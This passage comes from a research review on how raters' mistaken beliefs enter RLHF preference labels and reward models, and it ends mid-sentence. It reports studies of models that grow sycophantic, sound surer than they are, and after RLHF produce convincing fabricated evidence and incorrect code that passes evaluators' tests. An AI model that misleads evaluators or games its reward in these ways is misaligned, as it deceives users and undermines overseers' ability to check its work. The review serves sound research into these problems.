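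Neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video, so the experiment can't show whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them bolder, or both. With 46 people per group, it could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

The decision to keep only the most confident answers is a larger problem. Dandekar and colleagues defend it by saying that unsure answers on survey platforms often come from people who are rushing or not paying attention. That is plausible, but participants rated their confidence after watching the videos, so the videos could have affected which answers were kept. For example, someone might prefer the cautious clip in 9 pairs and the fast clip in 6, whichever video they watch. If watching the crash makes them less sure about 4 of the fast choices, the filter removes those 4, and their share of cautious answers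 rises from 60% to 82%. The video would have changed their certainty but not their preferences. Analyzing all the answers would help to rule this out.

It is also uncertain whether the videos worked by changing beliefs about the car. Watching a crash may make someone more alert to danger from any driver. The researchers tried to address this by asking participants, straight after the video, which skills the car should learn. GPT-4 then rated each written reply for safety on a scale from 1 to 10, and replies from people who had seen the crash got lower ratings. This suggests that the video affected what they thought of this car. But someone who has just watched a car leave its lane will naturally suggest that it learn to stay in its lane, and that reply would get a low rating even if the belief never influenced their choices between clips.

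A fourth group could separate the two explanations. Its members would watch the same crash but learn that it involved a different car with different software. If they became as cautious about the car in the clips as the people who thought they had seen that car crash, a general sense of danger would be the more likely cause. If only the people who thought they had seen the same car became more cautious, that would be good evidence for an effect of capability beliefs.

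The experiment also doesn't show whether the more cautious labels were better, a question the same paper addresses separately with a theory and a simulated grid. Still, random assignment makes it likely that something in the videos changed the ratings, and they changed in the direction we would expect if beliefs about capability affect ratings.

The nearest equivalent with a language model is probably an agent that acts over many steps. Suppose a coding agent could either edit a live database directly or make a backup first. A rater who trusts the agent may prefer the direct edit because it saves time, while one who expects mistakes may prefer the backup. Less can go wrong after a single answer to a factual question, so this kind of belief has less room to affect the rating.

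### What happens with language models

No published experiment seems to have changed what people believe a language model can do and then recorded which of two responses they prefer. The closest one found so far measures general impressions of a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. Each person first read a page introducing the model. A third read an accurate description, a third read a description of a stronger model from the same family, and the rest read a description of a weaker one. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

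Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for people who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after they used the model but did not disappear. The paper's main text gives no significance test for the remaining gap. That gap is more striking because 36 of the 54 people with a flattering description used the weakest model in its family, while 36 of the 54 with an unflattering one used the strongest.

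The quality of people's finished work depended on the model they had actually used, and the description had no detectable effect on it. Changes in their opinion of the model were predicted by whether it had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it, but not by the quality of their work. Noisy scores may partly explain why quality did not predict opinion, since they can hide a real link. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only loosely with those of human judges, who also agreed only loosely with one another. High expectations can also lower people's opinion of a model by making them easier to disappoint. In this study, people who had read the flattering description lowered their opinion with use, and people who had read the unflattering one raised it.

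Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data partly measure how well a model matches what people expected of it. Their evidence supports this for ratings of a model as a whole, but is weaker for the comparisons used to train a reward model. Both responses in a comparison usually come from the same model, so a generally high opinion of that model should help both equally. A belief about what the model can do changes a comparison only when it gives the rater a reason to prefer one response, for example when one contains "I can't open the file" and the other doesn't.

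Other experiments on expectations have had mixed results. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), participants chose between two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and the other with three stars but a better energy rating. Both were GPT-4o mini. People who picked the five-star version were more satisfied than those who picked the other (median 6.00 against 5.33) and rated its quality slightly higher. But because participants chose their own chatbot, people who care most about performance may differ in other ways from those who care about energy. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), telling people that a computer mouse had AI support raised their expectations but did not change how usable they found it or how well they performed. Expectations probably affect judgments of a mouse less than judgments of writing, because a mouse gives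 immediate feedback on every movement.

Labels saying whether a person or an AI wrote a text change which text raters choose. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 16,200 judgements of pairs in which a person had written one text and an AI model the other. Some raters saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels. For news summaries, raters chose the AI's text 55% of the time without labels, 39% with correct labels and 77% when it was labelled "Human Generated".

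Under the Bradley-Terry formula, swapping the labels reverses the result. A reward model fitted to the judgements with correct labels would score the AI's summary about 0.4 points below the human one, while one fitted to the judgements with swapped labels would score the same summary about 1.2 points above. Raters were asked which summary presented the most relevant information clearly, so by that standard, who wrote each summary should have made no difference.

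This is strong evidence that beliefs about a text's origin can affect preference labels, but it doesn't show why. Raters may have thought that AI writes badly, which is a belief about capability, or distrusted its facts. Some may have wanted to support human writers, which is a value. RLHF raters also normally know that both responses come from a model, so they don't see the contrast between human and AI that produced these swings. A similar contrast could arise if they thought one response came from an older or smaller model.

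Both human and AI judges favor writing more when it is attributed to a person. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judging literary passages chose the AI-written one 48% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 62% of the time when the label attributed it to a person. Thirteen AI models chose it 30% and 64% of the time under the same conditions. Developers who use AI judges may therefore get ratings that depend even more on what the judge is told about the source than ratings from people do.

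An experiment on capability beliefs could use the design of these studies and change only the information given to raters. Raters would compare pairs of chatbot responses, including the pair about the unreadable file. Researchers would tell one group that the model could open attachments and another that it could not. Neither group would see anything frightening or any hint about the model's general quality. Some pairs would differ only in something unrelated to attachments, such as grammar. If the information changed raters' choices about the file but not about grammar, a capability belief would be the most likely cause. The study would need no new training method and could use raters' existing comparison screens.

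## Do reward models learn raters' misconceptions?

A rater's false belief reaches users only if the reward model learns it from the labels and the policy then learns to exploit it. Researchers have studied both steps in language models, but mostly for beliefs about whether an answer is true or whether the model is sure of it. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence on beliefs about what a model can do.

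### How a false belief becomes a reward

Training fits a reward model to raters' choices, so the model learns how good the raters thought each response was. For the question about cracking knuckles, suppose raters who know the facts place the accurate answer 2 points above the false warning, and so choose it 88% of the time. If one label in five is then reversed by accident, the accurate answer's share falls to 73%, and the reward model scores it about 1 point above the warning instead of 2. The accurate answer still ranks higher, and more labels will make that ranking more certain.

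Now suppose there are no accidents, but 70% of the raters believe the warning and prefer it just as strongly. The accurate answer wins 35% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it about 0.6 points below the warning, no matter how many labels the model is trained on.

Theoretical work supports the optimistic half of this example. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Im and Li that moderate noise in the labels need not prevent learning if the data is well structured. A reward model also learns more from each label than a method that learns every pair of responses separately. In a toy example in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), each comparison involving a response helps place that response on a single scale. With K responses, this lowers the upper bound on the error by a factor of roughly √K, or about ten for 100 responses. But the toy example assumes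 that the labels are right on average. Combining comparisons in this way reduces the error from having too few labels, but it doesn't correct an error that most of the labels share.

Pooling can even spread such an error. A false belief about knuckles affects only a few prompts, but the belief that confident answers are usually right affects every factual question. A reward model can learn that second belief as a rule about wording and apply it to topics no rater saw.

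Training then pushes the policy toward the easiest way to score well. Suppose the reward model gives 2 points for being right and 1 point for sounding sure. The policy can earn all 3 points on questions it can answer correctly, and it can still earn 1 point on the others by sounding sure. Training therefore teaches it to sound sure even on questions it can't answer correctly, where a hedge would have helped the user.

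### Do confident answers hide mistakes from raters?

In an early test of this belief, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, told several models to respond either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the responses for several kinds of error, including factual ones, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 for each kind. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive responses. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary responses, but the crowdworkers marked more.

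This result comes the closest of any in these studies to isolating a false belief, because the crowdworkers were answering a question about facts rather than saying which response they liked. Length may explain part of it, since the cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims to check. The crowdworkers may also have disliked the cautious responses first and then come to believe they were less factual. In another test, they marked responses as less factual when the responses belonged to a different request, although relevance doesn't affect whether a statement is true. They seem to have assumed that a bad response probably contained errors.

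A separate group of crowdworkers scored overall quality and gave higher scores to responses that other people had rated as more assertive (a correlation of 0.68). Refusals lowered the scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Because different people judged the facts and the quality, the study can't show that a particular rater scored a response higher after missing an error in it.

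### From a dislike of hedges to a penalty

*Relying on the Unreliable* reports that raters were biased against hedges in the same datasets that had trained an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, so the researchers could compare the labels with the model. The bias in the labels was small. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones, and raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

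The reward model penalized hedging heavily. The researchers had it score answers to questions about countries' capitals, varying the phrase that introduced the answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged statements implies that the plain one would be chosen more than 99% of the time. This result is only loosely comparable to the raters' choices, because the test responses differed only in their wording, while the pairs in the datasets differed in many other ways that could outweigh a hedge.

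The same study compared versions of GPT-3 at different stages of training. The base model and the version trained on example answers used more hedges than emphatic phrases, but the version trained with RLHF did the reverse. These models are now very old, but the bias appears in the labels, the reward model and the policy.

A preference for longer responses can't explain why raters mark down hedged answers, because adding a hedge makes a response longer. A taste for plain prose could explain it, and so could a sensible inference that hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. When the researchers prompted nine models to show how sure they were on multiple-choice questions, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the emphatic ones 53%. A rater who couldn't check an answer therefore had some reason to mark a hedged one down. But this belief, though true of existing models, could do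 as much damage as a misconception. The policy can respond by deleting the hedge and keeping the wrong answer, and users can then learn less from the wording about whether the answer is right.

Later models still sound surer than they should. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, found that the assertiveness of GPT-4o's explanations had little to do with its internal certainty. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar problem in models that reason at length before answering. They scored how decisive each step of the reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 63% of a set of olympiad problems right, with a decisiveness score of 0.83. On a much harder exam it got only 6% right, but its decisiveness score was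 still 0.68. Its internal confidence, measured in three ways, also fell by much less than its accuracy. Raters' dislike of hedges is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the decisive wording wasn't simply covering up low internal confidence. Gani and colleagues also found that training a model to reason did not, by itself, bring its wording closer to its internal confidence.

### Reward models can exaggerate what raters like

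A reward model can also acquire a bias that its raters barely had. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to rewrite responses so that they became longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They measured two things:

- Skew is how often a model prefers the rewritten response.
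- Miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the majority of three people who saw the same pair.

Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features for the four reward models tested. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked.

Raters had also favored these features in the reward models' training data, though often only slightly. When only one response used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models tended to choose responses with these features (average correlation +0.36), while people slightly tended to avoid them (−0.12).

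A misconception is a poor explanation for this pattern. If the raters had thought that jargon shows expertise, people should also have preferred jargon when it was the main difference between two responses. More probably, jargon often appeared alongside something else that raters liked, and the reward model learned to favour jargon because it was easier to detect. The people who judged the rewritten pairs had not labelled the training data, so the two groups may also differ. Either way, a high score for jargon does not by itself show that raters held a false belief about it.

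Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to reduce this miscalibration by adding training pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and kept the original label. The new pairs give the reward model examples of responses that have the feature, such as jargon, and are still worse. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

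Miscalibration got slightly worse for two features, rising from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not been favouring either feature more often than people did, so the correction made them favour both too little. A developer using this method has to know in advance which feature to discourage and how much people like it. Methods that correct for a known false belief need similar knowledge, and none of them will find a misconception that the developer shares with the raters.

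Better reward models have not solved the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models, including the best then available, and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. The models also favoured the styles of particular language models and were affected by the order of the answers. An adjustment after training reduced some of the simpler biases, but others persisted. The results do not show whether these biases began with something raters believed.

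### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's mistake. The best-known study of its link to human feedback, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), tested now-outdated models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Sharma, Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful responses, other things being equal.

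These correlations can't show why raters liked agreement. They may have shared the user's view, found agreement pleasant, or noticed that the user was right. A second experiment tests the role of raters' beliefs more directly. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, chose between a response that agreed convincingly and one that corrected the user and explained why.

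Crowdworkers tended to prefer responses that corrected a user's misconception over responses that agreed with it, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The crowdworkers were not the user, so the agreeing responses weren't flattering them and probably persuaded them in some cases. Some may have just liked the writing, because they reported which response they preferred, not whether they thought it was true. The researchers also made the test deliberately hard by using a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts at each agreeing response.

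Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgements, on the same misconceptions. It scored a response that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but it still scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

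They then used the reward model to select the best of 4,096 responses from a model that had been told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. So for roughly half of those misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic response even though a truthful one was available.

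Stronger optimisation did not always increase sycophancy. Models repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem less often when the reward model picked the best of several responses, but more often as Claude 2's reinforcement learning went on. The details of training evidently matter as much as the bias in the reward model.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that studies of sycophancy do not evaluate how people perceive the models' responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that existing tests show where sycophancy occurs but not what causes it.

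### How much was there before any rater?

Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. To look for the source of sycophancy, Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the base model to the released one (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026).

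They separated how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. In a made-up example, a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and a wrong alternative 20%, a ratio of 3 to 1. A user's suggestion that cuts this ratio to a third makes the two answers equally likely. A later version of the model starts with 90% against 2%, a ratio of 45 to 1. The same suggestion cuts this to 15 to 1, so the model keeps its answer. Counting only changed answers would make the later version look less influenced by users, although the suggestion cut both ratios by the same factor.

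By this measure, every base model already deferred to a claim placed in the prompt, and deferred more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. Raters can't have caused this, because no rater had yet judged these models. The models could have learned it from human-written text, in which people often defer to experts.

The models' tendency to back down when challenged had a different origin. The researchers replied to each model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with later training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, whether those answers were firm or doubtful. When the objection named another answer, most of these versions gave up firm answers about as often as doubtful ones, which looks more like compliance than reconsidering the evidence.

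Preference labels could have caused that compliance. But post-training also includes imitating example answers, so the result does not show that raters were responsible, let alone that their beliefs were. Much larger commercial models may behave differently.

### Does training make people easier to fool?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments of model outputs before and after reinforcement learning. One model learned to answer questions about long stories and another learned to write short programs. Each had about 7 billion parameters. People with relevant experience judged whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

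After training, people approved of the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, while the outputs were hardly more correct. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories: reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories: reward model trained on judgements of this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
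| Programs: two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators tried at least as hard after the models' training as before it. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training. The trained story model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

The programming task is especially relevant to false beliefs because its reward in effect encoded a rater's mistaken belief that a program that passes a few simple tests must be correct. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program and relied on them to judge whether it worked, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. The trained model produced incorrect programs that passed all the tests the evaluators thought of, even though it was not trained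 on those tests. Its code was also harder to read, which made the evaluators depend even more on testing.

A later review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how typical this training was. It examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task received only a question, two possible answers and an argument, without the story, so they could reward the argument only for sounding plausible. The policy was given so little of each story that it could not have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

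The reviewers retrained the story model with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it now increased with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy was near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

This seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs still stands. The likely cause, however, has changed. Without the story, the reward model could not reward truth and the policy could not supply it, so the policy could only learn to argue better. According to the reviewers, the original team replied that the reward model's limited information was part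 of the design, since human evaluators also have limited information.

Both results fit the earlier example, in which being right earns 2 points and sounding sure earns 1. A policy that can find the right answer can earn more reward by learning to do so, even if the reward model also rewards style. The danger is greatest on tasks that the policy can't do and the rater can't check.

### Can a reward model know better than its raters?

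A reward model starts as a language model trained on a large amount of text, from which it may have learned that cracking knuckles is harmless, even if its raters believe otherwise. Raters' misconceptions would do less harm if the reward model's scores reflected what it learned from that text instead of the raters' mistakes.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that reward models' scores still conflict with some of their labels after training. The paper compares an OpenAssistant reward model's scores with the 160,800 human choices in Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on this data raised the share of choices that the scores matched from 57% to 74%, leaving 26% unmatched. On 8% of the pairs, the scores matched the human choice before training but not after.

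The researchers also asked a version of GPT-4 to label each response as helpful or harmless. Among the cases in which GPT-4 had a preference, it agreed with the rater 86% of the time when the reward model had agreed with the rater throughout, but only 34% of the time when the reward model had disagreed throughout. The two models were trained separately, yet they disagreed with many of the same labels, as we would expect if those labels were mistakes.

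There are also less favorable explanations. GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs, and the researchers found many of the pairs almost identical. A rater's choice between two such responses is close to random. The contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. At that rate, even a reward model that always matched the majority would contradict between 16% and 27% of individual labels, depending on how the disagreements were distributed. The two models may also share a bias, since AI judges have preferences of their own.

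*SEAL* is therefore evidence against reward models copying every label, but not against their learning misconceptions. Because a reward model fits the average, it can ignore one rater's odd choice and still adopt what most raters believe. This also limits how well a reward model can check data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to flag preference pairs that may have the wrong label. If that model learned from people with the same misconception as the raters, it will not flag the pairs that the misconception affected.

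A reward model that can identify the accurate answer may still learn raters' misconceptions, because predicting their mistakes lowers its training loss. In the earlier example, only 35% of raters choose the accurate answer. A reward model that scored answers by their accuracy and predicted that 88% of raters would choose the accurate one would have an average loss of 1.43 per label, compared with 0.65 for one that predicted 35%. Training therefore favours the reward model that predicts what raters will think is true. On pairs where raters are right, both approaches give the same scores, so we can't tell from those labels which one the reward model has learned. If mistakes are rare or hard to predict, it may learn the simpler approach of following the truth. A reward model that has learned a lot about people could also become better at predicting their mistakes.

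An experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that reward models can tell some true responses from false ones, but that their usual scores do not make full use of this ability. The researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful responses and the assistant agreed. With this addition and no new training, the reward model for Claude 2 picked more truthful responses. Asking raters to judge accuracy separately might strengthen the reward model's signal for truthfulness, though Hosking's crowdworkers were already doing this when they missed the errors in assertive responses.

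A direct test would use pairs of responses in which one is known to be correct but most raters choose the other. Researchers could train one reward model on the raters' labels and another on corrected labels, then compare them on new questions involving the same misconceptions. If only the first model preferred the false answers, the raters' mistaken beliefs would be the cause. The studies above either lack corrected labels or change the wording of responses without changing what raters believe.

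### Do AI judges have outdated beliefs about AI?

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. Newer models have since replaced all three. These judges preferred the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Replacing human raters with them would have made the bias towards flattery worse.

That experiment did not test what the judges assumed about other models' abilities, but those assumptions may be out of date. A language model learns about AI from text written before its training cutoff, and much of that text describes even older models. It will have read many statements that chatbots cannot open files or search the web. If it relies on those statements when judging a newer model, it may accept a false "I can't open the file" as honest, or treat a true report of a web search as invented.

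Some of these errors would be easier to prevent in an AI judge than in a person. A developer can ensure that the judge's instructions list the model's tools for every comparison. But if the list is missing, the judge may apply the same wrong assumption to millions of pairs, whereas a group of human raters would at least include some who had used a recent model.

Developers could check for this cheaply by repeating the attachment experiment suggested for human raters with an AI judge, and adding a condition with no note about the model's tools. If the verdicts without a note matched the verdicts with a note saying the model could not open attachments, the judge would be rating responses as if the model lacked that ability. If the notes made no difference, telling the judge about the model's tools would not be enough to correct its ratings.

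## Can choices alone show what a rater values and what the rater believes?

If developers knew which labels came from false beliefs, they could correct those labels without overruling anyone's values. The easiest place to look is in the labels they already have. Most of the evidence on whether those labels contain this information comes from economics, mathematical proofs and small simulated worlds, so it applies only indirectly to language models.

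### One choice, two unknowns

Suppose a rater compares two answers to a factual question. One asserts the answer flatly and the other hedges. To this rater, a correct assertion is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and the hedged answer is worth 0.6 either way. The rater thinks the assertion has a probability p of being right, so they pick it when

p − (1 − p)c > 0.6.

Here p is a belief, while c is a value: it measures how much the rater minds a confident mistake. Three raters might look like this:

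| Rater | Belief p | Cost c | Expected value of the assertion | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 1 | 0.80 | Assertion |
| Ben | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.64 | Assertion |
| Cleo | 0.7 | 1 | 0.40 | Hedge |

Ana and Ben make the same choice for different reasons. Ana minds mistakes but thinks one is unlikely here, while Ben thinks one is fairly likely but hardly minds mistakes. Cleo has the same values as Ana but makes the opposite choice.

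Suppose assertions like this one are right 70% of the time. If the developer told both raters this, Ana would switch to the hedge and Ben would keep his choice. Only Ana's label needs correcting, even though the two labels are identical.

Collecting more labels on the same pair helps a little. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters like Ana would choose the assertion 55% of the time and raters like Ben 51%, so with enough labels a developer could tell Ana from Ben. But the developer still couldn't tell Ana from a rater with p = 0.8 who doesn't mind mistakes at all, or from one with p = 0.95 and c = 3. All three give the assertion an expected value of 0.8, and the developer can learn only that value from the labels.

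If the developer also asks for p, each choice puts a limit on c. The rater picks the assertion when

c < (p − 0.6) / (1 − p).

Ben's choice at p = 0.7 shows that his c is below a third, and Cleo's shows that hers is above a third. Ana's choice at p = 0.9 shows only that her c is below 3, but other questions can narrow the range. If she picks the assertion when she is 85% sure and the hedge when she is 75% sure, her c lies between 0.6 and about 1.7. This works even if her beliefs are inaccurate, as long as they are the beliefs she used to choose.

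The calculation also assumes that Ana reports the probability that guided her choice, not one she came up with afterwards to justify it. She has to weigh outcomes by their probability, with no separate dislike of uncertainty. Her c has to stay the same across the questions, which is doubtful if one is about a bridge and another about a drug dose.

The developer also has to know what the hedge is worth to Ana. Ana is indifferent between the two answers when p is 0.8. So are a rater with c = 0 who values the hedge at 0.8 and a rater with c = 3 who values it at 0.2. To separate these three, the developer could offer a choice between the assertion and a reply worth nothing to the rater, such as a blank one. Ana would prefer the assertion if she thought it more than 50% likely to be right. The rater with c = 3 would need more than 75%, and the rater with c = 0 would prefer it at any chance above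 zero.

Telling every rater whether the assertion is right would lead careful raters to choose it whenever it was right and the hedge whenever it was wrong, whatever their c. False beliefs would not affect their labels, but the labels would still not show how sure the model should be before it asserts something.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove a general version of this point. In their example, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, raters who judge only by outcomes will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. Occasional mistakes by the raters would help distinguish the two cases, because under the Bradley-Terry model people make fewer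 mistakes when the gap in value is larger.

### What economists learned from choices

Economists faced the same difficulty long before RLHF. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder, who either accepts or leaves both of them with nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists took as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, works out the best offer for six types of proposer. With $100 to divide, they would offer:

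| What the proposer expects | Cares only about own money | Cares equally about both players |
|---|---|---|
| An offer of $0 has a 50% chance and $50 is certain to succeed | $25 | $50 |
| An offer of $0 is certain to fail and $50 is certain to succeed | $50 | $50 |
| An offer of $0 is certain to fail, $50 has a 50% chance and only $100 is certain to succeed | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four care only about their own money.

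Economists have usually avoided the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds this implausible, because people form their expectations from the same incomplete evidence that economists struggle with. The assumption can also lead to false conclusions about values. For example, students may ignore their own ability when they predict how much a degree will raise their earnings. A researcher who assumes they take their ability into account may conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings. Similarly, a developer who assumes Ana knows the true figure of 70% will infer from her label that her c is below a third, when it is actually 1.

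Manski's remedy is to ask people to state their expectations as probabilities. Survey respondents are generally willing to do this, but their answers aren't always accurate. In a 1994 survey, American workers put their chance of being burgled in the coming year at about 16% on average. A year later, only about 4% of a new sample said they had been burgled during that year. The first group's expectations about health insurance were much more accurate.

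Manski notes that even a researcher who has data on people's expectations still needs untestable assumptions about how preferences vary across the population. This matters for RLHF if each rater labels only a few pairs and the developer has to pool labels from different raters. Raters' beliefs and values are probably related, because people tend to expect a model to choose as they would, as He and colleagues found with GPT-4o. That would make pooling harder than if beliefs and values were unrelated.

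### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

When two explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this doesn't work for inferring preferences. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns those wants into actions, including false beliefs, biases and mistakes. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

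Suppose a rater always picks the accurate answer over the false one. The rater may want accuracy and choose what they want, want falsehood and always choose the opposite of what they want, or want nothing and pick accurate answers by reflex. All three explanations predict the same labels for every pair the rater could see, so we can't tell which is correct by collecting more labels.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any full explanation must let us work out the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The reflex explanation adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so it is nearly as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation that the rater wants falsehood is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses the reward and the planner.

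A realistic explanation is probably longer than the reflex one, because it would have to include facts such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but do not prove it, and their results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

People infer what others want all the time, and their inferences often agree. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this is possible because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply those assumptions. RLHF has one built in through the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that raters choose the response they value more at least half the time. That assumption rules out the rater who wants falsehood and always chooses badly, but it doesn't distinguish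 Ana from Ben.

### Inferring wants and beliefs together

A researcher can state these assumptions explicitly and see how much choices then reveal about values and beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers what a person wants from the route they take to lunch. It assumes that people mostly choose routes that suit their tastes and their beliefs about which restaurants are open, but that nearby treats can tempt them. The program compares many combinations of tastes, beliefs, susceptibility to temptation and random error, and gives more weight to those that make the observed route likely.

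In one case, the person takes a longer route, passes a closed noodle shop, and eats at a vegetarian café. They may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or they may have wanted the café all along and avoided the shorter route because it passes a doughnut shop. The program keeps both possibilities and works out how the person's beliefs and preferences are related. The route suggests that they like noodles if they believed the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

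When the researchers asked 40 people to explain this route, the three leading kinds of explanation matched the program's. In another test, the person chose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one, taking the long detour on the café trip. The program gave a 59% chance that the person preferred the café, despite the more frequent choice of doughnuts, because the detour looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 human judges, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

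These results show that the program draws roughly the same conclusions as people do, but not that the conclusions are right, since there was no real diner to ask. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human guesses.

A second trip could show whether the person had wanted noodles or was avoiding doughnuts. Someone who had wanted noodles would now know that the noodle shop was closed and should take the short route to the café, while someone avoiding doughnuts should take the detour again. This test works better than watching the first trip repeatedly, and it is the same as telling a rater the truth and seeing whether the label changes.

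### Beliefs about what happens next

Some researchers have tried to separate raters' values from their beliefs about what will happen after the behaviour they see. Most of this work is about agents that move through simple simulated worlds. Raters compare short clips, called segments or partial trajectories, that stop before the task is finished.

A robot is in a corridor of six numbered cells, with treasure in cell 6. Two raters want it to reach the treasure quickly, so each step that starts outside cell 6 loses the robot 1 point. In two clips, the robot starts in cell 2. It steps left to cell 1 in one clip and right to cell 3 in the other. One rater thinks the corridor has solid ends, while the other thinks it wraps around, so that a robot leaving cell 1 on the left reappears in cell 6.

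Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use a similar example to compare three ways in which a rater might score a clip:

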